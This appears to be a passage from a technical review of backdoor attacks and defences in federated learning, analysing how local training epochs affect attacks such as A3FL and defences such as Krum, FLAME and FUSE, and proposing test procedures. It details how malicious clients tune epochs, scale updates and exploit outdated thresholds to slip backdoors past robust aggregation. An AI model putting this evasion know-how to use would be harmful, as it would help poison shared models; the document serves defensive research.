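Lachnit and Karame recommend that honest clients train for ten epochs with a batch size of 32 and an initial learning rate of 0.15, keeping the default momentum, weight decay and per-round learning rate decay. They chose this setting from 24 combinations, looking for high clean accuracy and low attack success under four defences and without any defence.

Bulyan was the fourth defence, after FoolsGold, Krum and MultiKrum. It first selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median.

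The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, first under each attack's original settings and then under the recommended setting. The attackers also re-tuned their own training for the recommended setting. The attack lasted 100 rounds.

| Attack | No defence | FoolsGold | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6 → 85.3 | 95.0 → 72.8 | 83.1 → 57.4 |
| Chameleon | 72.3 → 12.3 | 71.5 → 11.6 | 29.3 → 15.1 |
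| DarkFed | 22.4 → 16.7 | 12.2 → 12.7 | 14.1 → 16.8 |
| FCBA | 52.6 → 3.4 | 39.4 → 23.5 | 7.0 → 27.2 |

Chameleon nearly fails under the recommended setting, but A3FL still succeeds most of the time during the attack. DarkFed was already weak. Two figures for FCBA are misleading because the model had collapsed. Clean accuracy was 11.6% for FCBA's 3.4% without a defence, and 14.2% for its original 7.0% under MultiKrum. The average attack success rate without a defence fell by 31 points, or 25 if FCBA is excluded.

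The benefit is more consistent after the attack. Without a defence, A3FL's success rate after the attack fell from 74.5% to 23.0%. Its lifespan fell from 1,000 rounds, the longest the experiment could measure, to 14. With FoolsGold, the lifespan fell from 994 rounds to eight. Lifespans fell by at least 94% in every case where the backdoor had originally outlasted the attack. The recommended setting is therefore most useful to an operator who can keep training honestly before releasing the model. A model released during the attack would still be exposed to A3FL.

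Krum and Bulyan work less well with this setting. Under Krum, A3FL's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.8% to 55.2%. Krum keeps only one client's update, and after about 150 steps that client's model has probably moved far towards its own data. Under Bulyan, A3FL's success rate reached 86.6%, and Chameleon's rose from 9.5% to 27.3%. Some of these increases may be due to the re-tuned attackers rather than the honest clients' longer training. Lachnit and Karame conclude that FoolsGold, or no defence at all, may be enough with well-chosen settings. With either of these or MultiKrum, the recommended setting lowered clean accuracy by at most five points without an attack.

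The improvement can't be credited to epochs alone, because the recommended setting also has smaller batches and larger steps than the usual default. With 500 images per client, training for ten epochs instead of two raises the number of steps from 14 to 70, and the smaller batches raise it further, to 150.

For A3FL, the recommended and original settings also differ in the honest clients' step size. Under the recommended schedule, it is about 0.055 at round 1,000, about 28 times as large as in A3FL's original attack window. As described earlier, a larger honest step size considerably shortens A3FL's lifespan even when the number of epochs stays the same.

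The search considered only ten and 20 epochs, so it could not have selected two or five, and it didn't include IBA, whose success rate after the attack was lowest at five. To isolate the effect of epochs, an experimenter could compare two, five and ten epochs against the same attackers, keeping batches of 32 and a step size of 0.15. Settings tuned to a particular defence may also do better. With no defence and attackers that re-tuned one setting at a time, batches of 16 and a step size of 0.1, still with ten epochs, lowered average attack success by a further 5.4 points and raised clean accuracy by 16.3 points.

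### The cost in computation

Lachnit and Karame argue that more local epochs add little or no total computation because training converges in fewer rounds. Their own figures contradict this:

| | Default setting | Recommended setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to reach 80% clean accuracy | 247 | 164 | 0.66 |
| Local epochs per round | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Total epochs for a client in every round | 494 | 1,640 | 3.3 |
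| Total local steps, with 500 images | 3,458 | 24,600 | 7.1 |

The recommended setting cuts communication by a third but requires clients to process 3.3 times as many examples. To break even on computation, it would have had to reach 80% accuracy in 49 rounds. Training time increases by a factor between the ratios for epochs and steps, depending on how efficiently a device handles small batches. If the operator runs a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping at a target accuracy, clients train for five times as many epochs.

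Whether training finishes sooner depends on how long communication takes. Let c be the time per round for communication and waiting, and e the time for one local epoch. The recommended setting is faster if

164 · (c + 10e) < 247 · (c + 2e),

which means that c must be more than about 14 times e. If an epoch takes ten seconds on a phone, communication and waiting must take at least 138 seconds per round. That is plausible for phones on slow connections, but much less so for a few banks or hospitals with fast links. The calculation assumes that an epoch takes equally long at both batch sizes, so the real threshold is probably somewhat higher.

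Extra local computation may also be less effective than the same computation spread over more rounds. *C2A* (2024), which proposes a way to adapt a small part of a model to each client, compared methods while keeping the product of local epochs and rounds constant. Accuracy fell as local epochs increased, which the paper attributes to client drift.

Lachnit and Karame assume that the coordinator searches for good settings before deployment. For this, the coordinator needs a dataset that resembles the clients' data, and must search again if the model or task changes substantially.

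### How far the results apply

All of these experiments concern image classification, and the direct evidence on epochs comes from one small network on CIFAR-10. Lachnit and Karame repeated some tests with two larger image networks and with Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, but there they varied the step size, not the number of epochs. They acknowledge that the settings may behave differently in other tasks, such as training generative models, and with other architectures, such as transformers.

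Newer attacks may also be more persistent. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor that, without a defence, kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack. The attack trains the model to represent triggered images much like ordinary images of the target class, so honest training is less likely to undo the change. A3FL lasted about as long in the same comparison. The recommended setting cut A3FL's lifespan to 14 rounds, so it might shorten SPA's as well, but Lachnit and Karame did not test SPA.

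No one appears to have published an independent replication by early December 2026. In a partly contrary result, Bouchiha and colleagues found that longer local training weakened the FLAME defence in systems without a server.

The old default also remains in use. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), from November, tests its defence with two local epochs, batches of 64 and an initial step size of 0.1. Its 20 clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, so an average client takes about 78 steps in two epochs, compared with 14 in Lachnit and Karame's default setting.

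## Allowing for attackers who choose their own number of local epochs

A server can instruct every client to train for ten local epochs, but it receives only the finished updates. A malicious client can train for two epochs or 50, multiply its update, or send numbers it calculated without training. A test in which malicious clients train for the same number of epochs as honest clients covers only one of the attacker's options.

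### Why the server cannot check

The simplest control is a time limit on local training. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, that real servers may impose one. They add that it could hamper attacks such as IBA, which trains its trigger generator until the attack works well enough on the client's own model. But an attacker with faster hardware can still run more epochs than other clients in the same time. If a slow phone needs the whole period for two epochs, a computer ten times as fast can complete 20.

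Zero-knowledge proofs could do more, because they let a client prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its data. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, list four schemes for proving that a client followed the prescribed training procedure, but describe this research as still at an early stage. Trusted hardware is an alternative, but every client would need a suitable chip.

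Proofs that need less computation also verify less. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which is about monitoring water systems, a client takes 12 seconds to prove that few of 32 randomly chosen rows in a batch of 1,024 break physical rules. The proof doesn't show that the client used this batch to compute its update. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) mentions proofs that a client has done a minimum amount of computation. These would expose a client that skipped training, but not one that trained for too long.

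Even a complete proof of training would not stop data poisoning, because a client can follow the procedure exactly on mislabelled examples. The proof would also have to fix the size of the dataset, since two epochs on 5,000 images take ten times as many steps as two epochs on 500.

### Attacks with and without local training

The number of malicious epochs, E_m, matters whenever a malicious client trains a model to produce its update, as in A3FL, Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA. If the client also multiplies the update, E_m mainly affects what the model learns, because the multiplier can compensate for a small update.

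E_m has no effect on an attacker that calculates its update directly from honest clients' updates, as the untargeted version of A Little Is Enough does. The backdoor version instead trains a poisoned model and then keeps its parameters within the range where honest clients' parameters are likely to fall.

Lachnit and Karame left one of their 15 surveyed attacks out of their experiments because it requires access to honest clients' updates, which attackers rarely have. In *Poisoning with Cerberus*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023) tested the backdoor version of A Little Is Enough without this access, on CIFAR-100 with clients whose data differed. Its success rate stayed below 12% under 12 of 14 defences and combinations of defences. Testing against an attacker that knows the honest updates is still useful as a worst case, but varying E_m won't make that test any harder.

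### Unequal training in published attacks

Fourteen papers in Lachnit and Karame's survey give the number of local epochs for both malicious and honest clients. In these papers, malicious clients train for one to 15 epochs, and honest clients train for one to five, usually two.

Comparing epoch counts alone can be misleading, because some attackers also use smaller steps than honest clients. Attackers and honest clients use the same batch size in all 14 papers, so multiplying epochs by step size gives a rough idea of how far a client can move its model. The table compares this product for nine of the attacks. Of those not yet described, 3DFed disguises malicious updates with noise and decoy models, and DBA splits a trigger among several clients. Model replacement is the attack from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*.

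| Attack | Honest epochs | Malicious epochs | Step size, malicious ÷ honest | Epochs × step size, malicious ÷ honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DFed | 2 | 15 | 1 | 7.5 |
| A Little Is Enough | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model replacement | 2 | 15 | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| FCBA, DBA | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A3FL, IBA | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cerberus | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| DarkFed | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A real attacker could train for 15 epochs, so it is fair to test large ratios. However, these ratios inflate an attack's reported strength because the experimenters chose settings that suit the attacker and left honest clients at the usual two epochs. In the two-group model from the previous section, the backdoor's strength is 0.36 when malicious clients train for 15 epochs and honest clients for two, but 0.10 when both train for 15. An operator who can raise E_h therefore faces a weaker attack than the one reported.

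There can also be an imbalance when the numbers are equal. A3FL has a ratio of 1 only because its honest clients' step size dropped sharply when the attack began. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's official code also allows triggered images to contain impossible pixel values. Correcting this error significantly weakened the attack, although it still reached 96.9% success against plain averaging in their benchmark.

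### Fitting the backdoor without standing out

When an attacker trains for more local epochs, its model responds more reliably to the trigger, but its update also moves further from those of honest clients, as in the earlier example with unequal steps.

A backdoor that always works in the malicious client's own model may work less well in the global model. *A3FL* (2023) reports that both A3FL and Cerberus reached 100% success on the malicious client's model, but only A3FL was highly successful on the global model. Once the local model responds to every trigger, more epochs can add little to its success rate but may still move the update further away.

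Cerberus is designed to limit this distance by adjusting the trigger so that the model needs to change less, and by penalising differences from a model trained on clean data. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless found that the attack's success could rise and then fall as malicious clients trained for longer. They compared one, three and six rounds of local training on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, under 12 defences. They suggest that success may have fallen because the malicious models moved so far from the honest ones that the defences identified them as abnormal.

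This is plausible for a filter such as Krum, but they didn't test it directly. It doesn't apply to defences that only add noise and never exclude a client. The experiment used only three training lengths, which is too few to locate the best E_m precisely.

*POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern with an attack that changes only a few layers of the network. In each round, the attack searches for layers that carry the backdoor well. The experiments used a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, with 10% malicious clients. Honest clients trained for two epochs and malicious clients for two, four or six. The server used the robust learning rate defence (RLR), which reverses a parameter's update when too few clients agree on its direction. The table gives the average success rate over the last ten rounds and the share of rounds in which the defence accepted the malicious update.

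| Malicious epochs | Success, 2 search steps | Accepted, 2 search steps | Success, 5 search steps | Accepted, 5 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.2% | 64% | 85.7% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 88.9% | 96.5% | 89.2% | 97.5% |

Extra training helped a great deal after a short search for layers but hardly at all after a longer one, so the additional epochs mainly made up for a poor choice of layers. With ten search steps, two epochs were enough for 90.6% success, and the whole process took 127 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for two search steps and six epochs.

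Acceptance rose with E_m, the opposite of what we would expect from the explanation for Cerberus. This may be because POLAR leaves most layers close to those of an honest model, so longer training makes less of the update look unusual. But RLR adjusts individual parameters rather than rejecting whole clients, so it isn't clear what acceptance means here. The paper also gives two acceptance rates, 93% and 97.5%, for what appears to be the same full-search experiment, so differences of a few points may not be meaningful.

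### Making up for rarer attacks

Malicious clients may take part only occasionally, which gives honest clients time to weaken the backdoor. Yu and colleagues tested an attacker that acted every second or third round and varied its number of local epochs, E_m, from two to six. Under FLAME, attack success increased markedly at four epochs when the attacker acted every second round, and at five when it acted every third. Under RLR, success rose more gradually. They conclude that doubling the epochs nearly compensates for attacking half as often.

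The two-group model gives a similar result. If a malicious client takes 14 steps in every second round instead of every round, the backdoor's average strength falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Taking 28 steps in those rounds raises it to 0.09. Longer training makes up for missed rounds only while the malicious client is still far from its optimum.

The evidence for POLAR is less clear. In another experiment, which used two malicious epochs, POLAR was about as successful under RLR when it attacked only once in five rounds, so extra epochs had little lost success to restore. LP Attack, an older attack on selected layers, lost almost all its effectiveness under RLR when it attacked less often, so its improvement with longer training is more informative.

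### Why longer malicious training levels off

In the two-group model, longer malicious training brings diminishing returns. When honest clients train for 2 epochs, raising E_m from 2 to 10 triples the backdoor's strength, from 0.10 to 0.30. Going from 10 to 20 adds 0.09, and going from 20 to 40 adds 0.05.

An attacker can get past this plateau by multiplying its update. If both groups train for 20 epochs and the malicious clients multiply their updates by ten, the strength rises from 0.10 to 0.53 under plain averaging. A test that varies only E_m could therefore reach a plateau and still greatly underestimate the attacker.

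Lachnit and Karame's experiments with plain averaging also show that the best E_m need not be the largest. For each number of honest epochs, they identified the malicious number with the highest attack success:

| Attack | E_m in the original attack | Best E_m at 2 honest epochs | At 5 | At 10 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 2 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Chameleon | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DarkFed | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
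| FCBA | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The attack was strongest with E_m equal to E_h in only three of these 16 cases. The original settings were not always best for the attacker either, since A3FL and DarkFed did better with many more epochs than their designers used.

Plain averaging doesn't filter out any clients, so detection can't explain why fewer epochs were sometimes better for the attacker. Very long training by a malicious client may overfit that client's data or destabilise the global model. The differences may also be due to chance, since attack success changes little near a plateau and each result comes from a fixed random seed.

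### Attackers who adapt to the honest settings

The server sends its training settings to every client, so attackers can adjust their attacks to them. Honest clients could try to prevent this by using unpredictable settings, but Lachnit and Karame found that doing so damages ordinary training. When each client chose its epochs, batch size and other settings at random, clean accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six combinations of attack and aggregation rule.

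They tested two kinds of adaptive attacker against the setting they recommend for honest clients. The greedy attacker sets each of its own settings to the value that worked best when only that setting varied. The stochastic attacker uses a search algorithm to tune all its settings together. The table gives A3FL's success rate as a percentage.

| Defence | Original settings for both groups | Recommended honest setting, greedy attacker | Recommended honest setting, stochastic attacker |
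|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 95.0 | 52.5 | 72.8 |
| MultiKrum | 83.1 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Krum | 15.7 | 7.5 | 57.4 |

Under FoolsGold, the recommended setting appears to lower attack success by 42.5 percentage points against the greedy attacker, but by only 22.2 points against the stochastic attacker. Tuning the attacker's settings jointly therefore removes nearly half of the apparent protection. The difference is even larger under Bulyan, where the greedy attacker reaches 29.6% attack success and the stochastic attacker reaches 86.6%.

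The greedy attacker takes its values from experiments without a defence, so they are not tuned to the filter it faces. Values that work well individually may also fail together. For DarkFed without a defence, the greedy choices reduced clean accuracy to 11.4% and attack success to 0.2%, while the joint search kept clean accuracy at 84.3% and achieved 16.7% attack success.

Lachnit and Karame consider the greedy attacker a close approximation of the stochastic one and used it to select the recommended honest setting. The approximation is poor for A3FL under these defences. A search against the stochastic attacker might have led to a different recommendation.

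The comparison with the original settings is also uneven, because the attackers in those settings did not adapt to the defences. Under FoolsGold, this probably understates the benefit of the recommended setting, since a tuned attacker might have exceeded 95.0% against the original honest setting. Under Krum, tuning the attacker separately against each honest setting would show how much of the increase in attack success comes from better tuning.

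### What the attacker must be free to change

The ranking of defences can reverse depending on whether malicious clients multiply their updates. Dao and colleagues compared two backdoor attacks that use a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10. In the first, malicious clients spread the backdoor over 300 rounds without multiplying their updates, and in the second, they all insert it in a single round by multiplying them. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

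| Defence | 300 rounds, not multiplied | One round, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |

The trimmed mean and norm clipping stop the large updates but not the many small ones. Krum stops the small updates but lets the large ones through, because the multiplied malicious updates lie close to one another and Krum treats them as the honest group. The table shows that a defence can perform very well against one attacker and fail against another, but it does not separate the effects of timing and multiplication, which change together here.

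A test of a defence at any given E_h should therefore let the attacker change:

- E_m, from one epoch to at least 20, including values below E_h.
- Step size, batch size and any multiplier, jointly with E_m and with the defence in place.
- The rounds in which malicious clients act, and whether they act together.
- The method itself, including at least one attack that calculates its update without training.

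The attacker should have the same tuning budget at every E_h, and any time limit in the test should match the one the real server enforces. The highest success rate among many runs is partly due to luck, so the experimenter should repeat the most successful attack with new random seeds and report the results of the new runs.

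## Checking that a defence still works when local training is longer

Many defences depend on a setting chosen at one training length, such as a maximum update size, a minimum similarity or the number of clients to reject. If honest clients then train for ten epochs instead of one, their updates grow and differ more from one another, and the old setting may no longer separate them from malicious updates. The operator can keep the setting and reject honest clients, or loosen it and accept more malicious updates.

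### How a threshold goes out of date

The one-parameter model from earlier sections shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the server rejects any update more than 0.28 from the honest mean. This limit accepts 95% of honest updates when clients take one local step of size 0.1.

| Honest steps | Honest updates rejected at the old limit of 0.28 | New limit that accepts 95% | New limit ÷ mean honest update |
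|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 54% | 0.88 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 76% | 1.78 | 2.0 |

At 20 steps, the old limit rejects three quarters of honest updates. To accept 95% of them again, the operator must make the limit more than six times as large, and some malicious updates then pass. For example, a malicious client that takes five steps towards −1 sends an update of −0.41. When honest clients take one step, this update lies 0.51 from the mean of their updates, so the server rejects it. When they take five steps, it lies 0.82 from the mean, which is within the new limit of 0.88.

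Although the retuned limit is looser in absolute terms, it is slightly tighter relative to the mean honest update at 20 steps than at one, because the mean grows faster than the spread. Retuning can therefore preserve protection against an attacker who must outweigh the honest clients. It helps less against an attacker who needs to move certain parameters a fixed distance just before training ends, because one accepted update can now lie six times as far from the honest mean.

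Reducing the step size in proportion to 1/K shrinks the spread of honest updates instead. At 20 steps, a limit of 0.19 would accept 95% of them. The old limit of 0.28 would still work for honest clients, but it could also let through malicious updates that the lower limit would reject.

### Norm clipping and norm filters

Norm clipping doesn't reject any clients, so counting rejections won't reveal an outdated threshold. Instead, training slows. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 in the same model, the mean honest update after clipping rises from 0.28 at five steps to 0.32 at 20, compared with a rise from 0.41 to 0.88 without clipping. Clients would therefore do four times as much work for 17% more progress per round.

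Setting the threshold to the median length of the current updates avoids most of this problem, because the median grows with the updates. But it still shortens the updates of clients that train for more steps than most.

Some rules reject long updates instead of shortening them. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one called H-nobs in a system that multiplies each client's update by the client's loss, so that clients with poor accuracy get more influence. Across seven attacks, H-nobs rejected 22% to 36% of updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest loss. It caught 61% to 69% of malicious updates overall, but none under its worst attack.

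Every client in that comparison took a single local step, so the number of local steps did not cause the false rejections. The rejections show a more general weakness of norm filters, which can't distinguish an update that an attacker has scaled up from one that is large for a legitimate reason, such as the client having more data than the others.

### Distance filters

Krum and MultiKrum have no fixed distance limit, so an increase in update size alone does not change which updates they select. These defences fail when honest updates are so far apart that malicious ones no longer stand out.

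Bouchiha and colleagues measured how strongly several rules depend on agreement between honest clients. In their serverless benchmark, BackDFL, each of 20 clients filters the models of its ten neighbours. The table shows the highest attack success rate for any honest client, in per cent. The attack is the A3FL backdoor on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs, with 15% malicious clients and five local epochs.

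| Rule | Data shuffled across clients | Data divided unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 58.2 | 52.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 42.0 | 39.0 |
| MultiKrum | 4.9 | 85.1 |
| FLAME | 4.7 | 36.4 |
| ABALANCE | 4.8 | 7.4 |

MultiKrum almost completely blocks the attack on shuffled data. On uneven data it does worse than plain averaging, which has a rate of 58.4%, possibly because the malicious clients share a goal and so their updates lie closer together than the honest ones. Norm clipping and the trimmed mean protect less than MultiKrum on shuffled data but do not get worse on uneven data.

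This table shows that good results on shuffled data do not mean a defence will work when honest updates disagree, whatever the cause. It does not show how longer training affects MultiKrum, because the number of epochs is the same throughout. The problem is hard to detect from clean accuracy, since MultiKrum's lowest accuracy for any honest client fell only from 94.1% to 92.5%.

### Clustering by direction

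Cosine similarity measures how closely two updates point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Longer local training can change it by changing the updates' directions, but scaling up an update does not affect it.

Suppose a model has many parameters and honest clients' deviations from their mean are unrelated. With the relative spreads from the one-parameter model, two honest updates then typically have a similarity of about 0.33 after one local step, 0.45 after five and 0.48 after 20. As honest clients train for longer, a filter that rejects updates below a fixed similarity would become more lenient, while one that treats high similarity as a sign of collusion would become stricter and might start to penalise honest clients.

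FLAME also compares the directions of updates, but it has no fixed similarity limit, and it clips updates to their median length. *FLAME* (2021) reports that the defence blocked all the backdoor attacks in its main tests. The paper also examines the number of clients and the differences between their data. Bouchiha and colleagues also varied the number of local epochs, on GTSRB and HAR, a set of smartphone sensor readings labelled with six activities. The table gives FLAME's results in per cent.

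| Local epochs | GTSRB, highest attack success | GTSRB, lowest clean accuracy | HAR, highest attack success | HAR, lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 91.9 | 21.8 | 96.2 |
| 5 | 36.4 | 93.5 | 23.5 | 96.0 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 22.8 | 95.4 |

On GTSRB, attack success rises almost fivefold between one and ten epochs. Clean accuracy improves slightly, so an operator who watched only clean accuracy would think ten epochs was better. On HAR, the number of epochs makes almost no difference, and FLAME keeps attack success only slightly above the 17% expected from random guessing among six classes at every setting. Without a defence, attack success on HAR is 98.1% at five epochs.

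Bouchiha and colleagues explain the decline on GTSRB by the larger and more varied honest updates that long training produces, which make a less adaptive rule difficult to calibrate. If this is right, smaller batches should have a similar effect, because they also increase the number of steps. Their tests of batch size on GTSRB, all apparently at five epochs, allow a rough check:

| Batch size | Steps, relative to batches of 64 | No defence | FLAME | ABALANCE |
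|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 51.0 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 48 | 1.3 | 53.6 | 32.3 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 2 | 58.4 | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 61.2 | 51.3 | 57.6 |

FLAME's results fit the explanation well. Attack success rises with every increase in the number of training steps. Five epochs with batches of 16 take about as many steps as ten epochs with batches of 32, and the attack success rates are similar (51.3% and 47.8%). The attack itself also becomes stronger, but most of the rise is due to a loss of protection, since success increases by 41 percentage points under FLAME and by only ten without a defence.

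A more plausible reason is that honest updates differ more in direction. Their size is probably not the reason, since FLAME's clipping threshold rises with their median length. Bouchiha and colleagues did not report how similar the honest clients' updates were or how often they were wrongly rejected, which would test the direction explanation directly.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, in a separate GTSRB test with A3FL, FLAME kept attack success between 3% and 6% at all levels of heterogeneity, even when the data was more uneven than in the epoch test, so some other setting, perhaps the length of the attack, must matter a great deal. Second, filtering is harder for individual clients than for a server, because each client compares only ten neighbours and its own model may already contain the backdoor. The decline might be smaller with a server that receives every update.

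### Thresholds that adapt

ABALANCE is Bouchiha and colleagues' own modification of BALANCE, a rule for training without a server from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024). A client accepts a neighbour's model if its distance is below a threshold that the client recalculates in every round:

threshold = min(m + v, previous threshold) / (1 + w·v).

Here m is the median distance to the neighbours' models, v is the typical deviation from that median, and w is a weight that depends on the round. Because the formula is based on measured distances, it should need less manual tuning when the number of epochs changes. Bouchiha and colleagues report that ABALANCE works better than FLAME when local training is longer, particularly on HAR.

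The batch-size results on GTSRB do not support this. Halving the batch size from 32 to 16 raised attack success under ABALANCE from 7.4% to 57.6%, almost as high as without a defence. Smaller batches also make gradients noisier, so they are not a perfect substitute for more epochs, but a rule that adapts to larger and more varied updates should handle both. Attack success was also higher at a batch size of 48 than at 32, the benchmark's default, so the low figure at 32 may partly reflect chance.

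One weakness of the formula is that the threshold can never rise from one round to the next. If an operator increases the number of epochs during training, honest clients' distances may grow while the threshold keeps falling, so the clients would need to reset it.

Second, the threshold does not grow in proportion to the distances. Suppose m is 1, v is 0.2 and w is 1. In the first round, before there is a previous threshold, the formula gives 1.2/1.2 = 1, which equals the median distance. If longer training makes all distances five times as large, m becomes 5 and v becomes 1, so the formula gives 6/2 = 3, only 60% of the new median. A client that accepted about half of its neighbours before would now accept fewer. Dividing v by m in the denominator would remove this dependence on scale.

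### Server reference updates

In defences such as FLTrust, the server trains a reference update. When clients train for longer, the server must too, but matching the number of epochs is not enough. With batches of 64 and incomplete batches dropped, a server with 100 images takes one step per epoch, while a client with 500 images takes seven. Over ten epochs, the server takes ten steps and the client takes 70. To match the client's steps, the server would need 70 passes over its 100 images, and the reference update might then overfit to them.

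Sun and colleagues tested the case where the steps do match. Their defence, FUSE, gives the server 20 labelled examples of each class. The server trains on each class separately to get one reference update for each, then approximates each client's update as a positive mixture of these references. The residual is the share of the update's squared length that no such mixture can reproduce.

Each round has ten honest and four malicious updates, and the server rejects four of these 14. It first rejects updates whose mixture is far larger than the median, and then those with the largest residuals. The table gives results on MNIST over 1,000 rounds. Clients used all their data in every step, so there was no gradient noise from mini-batches. The rejection rates combine results from seven attacks.

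| Local steps | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under worst attack | Median honest residual | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.95% | 92.35% | 0.139 | 88% | 5% |
| 2 | 94.98% | 91.33% | 0.246 | 81% | 8% |
| 5 | 96.06% | 91.45% | 0.358 | 79% | 8% |

The attack from *Fall of Empires* did the most damage at every setting. Compared with training without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points at one local step and 4.6 points at five. Longer training also improved the model, so accuracy under this attack was only 0.9 points lower at five steps than at one. Five of the other six attacks had almost no effect at any setting.

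Dividing by the squared length removes the effect of size, so the growing residual reflects a change in direction. With one step, a client's update is close to a weighted average of the updates for its classes. In later steps, the server's references come from models that have each trained on one class, while the client's model has trained on a mixture, so their paths differ even when the number of steps is the same.

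At one step, 95% of honest updates had residuals below 0.26. At five steps, the median honest residual was 0.358, so a fixed limit of 0.26 would have rejected more than half of the honest updates. FUSE avoids this by always rejecting four updates. The errors in the last two columns are therefore linked, because each time the server misses a malicious update, it rejects an honest one instead.

The median honest residual stays well below the residuals of the attacks that FUSE detects by structure, which range from 0.49 to 1.00. Sun and colleagues conclude this about honest residuals in general, but at five local steps a tenth of them were above 0.53. The experiment used one random seed and a small network, and five steps is far less training than ten epochs in most systems. Sun and colleagues limit their guarantees to small numbers of local steps.

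### When the robust rule handles each step separately

A defence can also avoid the problem by never aggregating the sum of many local steps. Neto, Bakshi and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, CYBER-0, in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization*. CYBER-0 needs no gradients. In each local step, a client changes the model slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and measures the difference in loss. The client sends these differences to the server, which can recreate the random directions. The server then applies the trimmed mean to each local step separately.

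Neto and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and the data differed between clients. Every run used 20,000 local steps in total.

| Local steps per round | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 92.7% ± 0.4 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 92.6% ± 0.3 |
| 50 | 400 | 92.8% ± 0.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 92.4% ± 0.2 |

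The small drop at 100 steps could easily be due to chance. In a later version of the work, Egger and colleagues used the attack from *Fall of Empires* and very uneven data. They also found similar accuracies for most settings when total computation was fixed, but worse results with many local steps and few rounds.

These results do not show that ordinary filters can cope with 100 local steps. In the 2024 experiment, the trimmed mean filtered the loss difference from a single step at every setting. The experiment also fine-tuned an already capable model with a very small step size of 0.000001, so clients had little opportunity to drift apart. Sending ordinary gradients for every step would be impractical because each one is as large as the model.

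### Honest clients that train for different lengths

So far, all honest clients have taken the same number of steps. In practice, clients with more data take more steps for the same number of local epochs, E, and a robust aggregation rule may treat the resulting differences between their updates as disagreement.

Suppose most honest clients take five steps, a few take 20, and all have the same optimum. If the server sets its limit to accept 95% of updates from the five-step clients, it will reject 68% of updates from the 20-step clients. The 20-step clients have the most data, so rejecting their updates loses more information than rejecting the same number from smaller clients. Raising E from one to ten multiplies the difference in steps between large and small clients by ten, at least until both groups approach their optima.

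Training usually failed when Lachnit and Karame let each client choose its settings at random. Step size, momentum, weight decay and batch size varied along with the number of epochs, so the experiment does not show that unequal epochs caused the failures. A few clients with large steps and high momentum might have been enough to destabilise training. A clearer test would vary only the number of epochs between clients, first without an attack.

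Dividing each update by the number of steps would put honest clients' updates on a similar scale, but the server would have to trust the step counts that clients report. A malicious client could take 20 steps and report one, making its update after the division 20 times as large as that of an honest client doing the same work. Giving every client the same number of steps is safer, but clients with little data then repeat their examples more often. With batches of 32, 70 steps amount to about 45 passes over 50 images, which may cause overfitting.

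The time limits that Dao and colleagues discuss are another threshold that depends on E, and they can also make training unequal among honest clients. A phone that needs ten seconds per epoch can finish two epochs within a one-minute limit, but not ten. The server must then exclude the phone, accept a partly trained update or extend the deadline, which also gives attackers more time.

### A test procedure

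The following procedure checks whether a defence still works at a new number of local epochs. It requires a simulation or a group of trusted clients, because the operator must know which updates are honest.

1. **Measure honest updates without a defence or an attack.** At both the old and the new E, record the length of each update, its distance from the median update and its similarity to the other updates. If the defence uses a server reference, record the similarity to that as well. Do this early, midway and late in training, and note each client's number of steps.

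2. **Switch on the defence with its old settings, still without an attack.** Every rejection is now a false one. For norm clipping, record the share of updates that the server shortens and how much of their length remains. Also record accuracy for the worst-served clients, since the average can hide the loss of a small group. Sun and colleagues left the filter off in their runs without an attack, so their accuracy figures for those runs do not include the cost of false rejections.

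3. **Retune the defence.** Choose an acceptable rate of false rejections, such as 5%, set the threshold on one group of honest clients and check it on another. About 500 independent updates are enough to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points. Updates from the same client resemble one another, so a small group of clients needs more.

4. **Attack the system at both values of E.** Run each attack with no defence, with the old settings and with the new ones. Let the attackers retune their own training each time, as the previous section recommends. Record clean accuracy, attack success, and the shares of malicious and honest updates that the server rejects.

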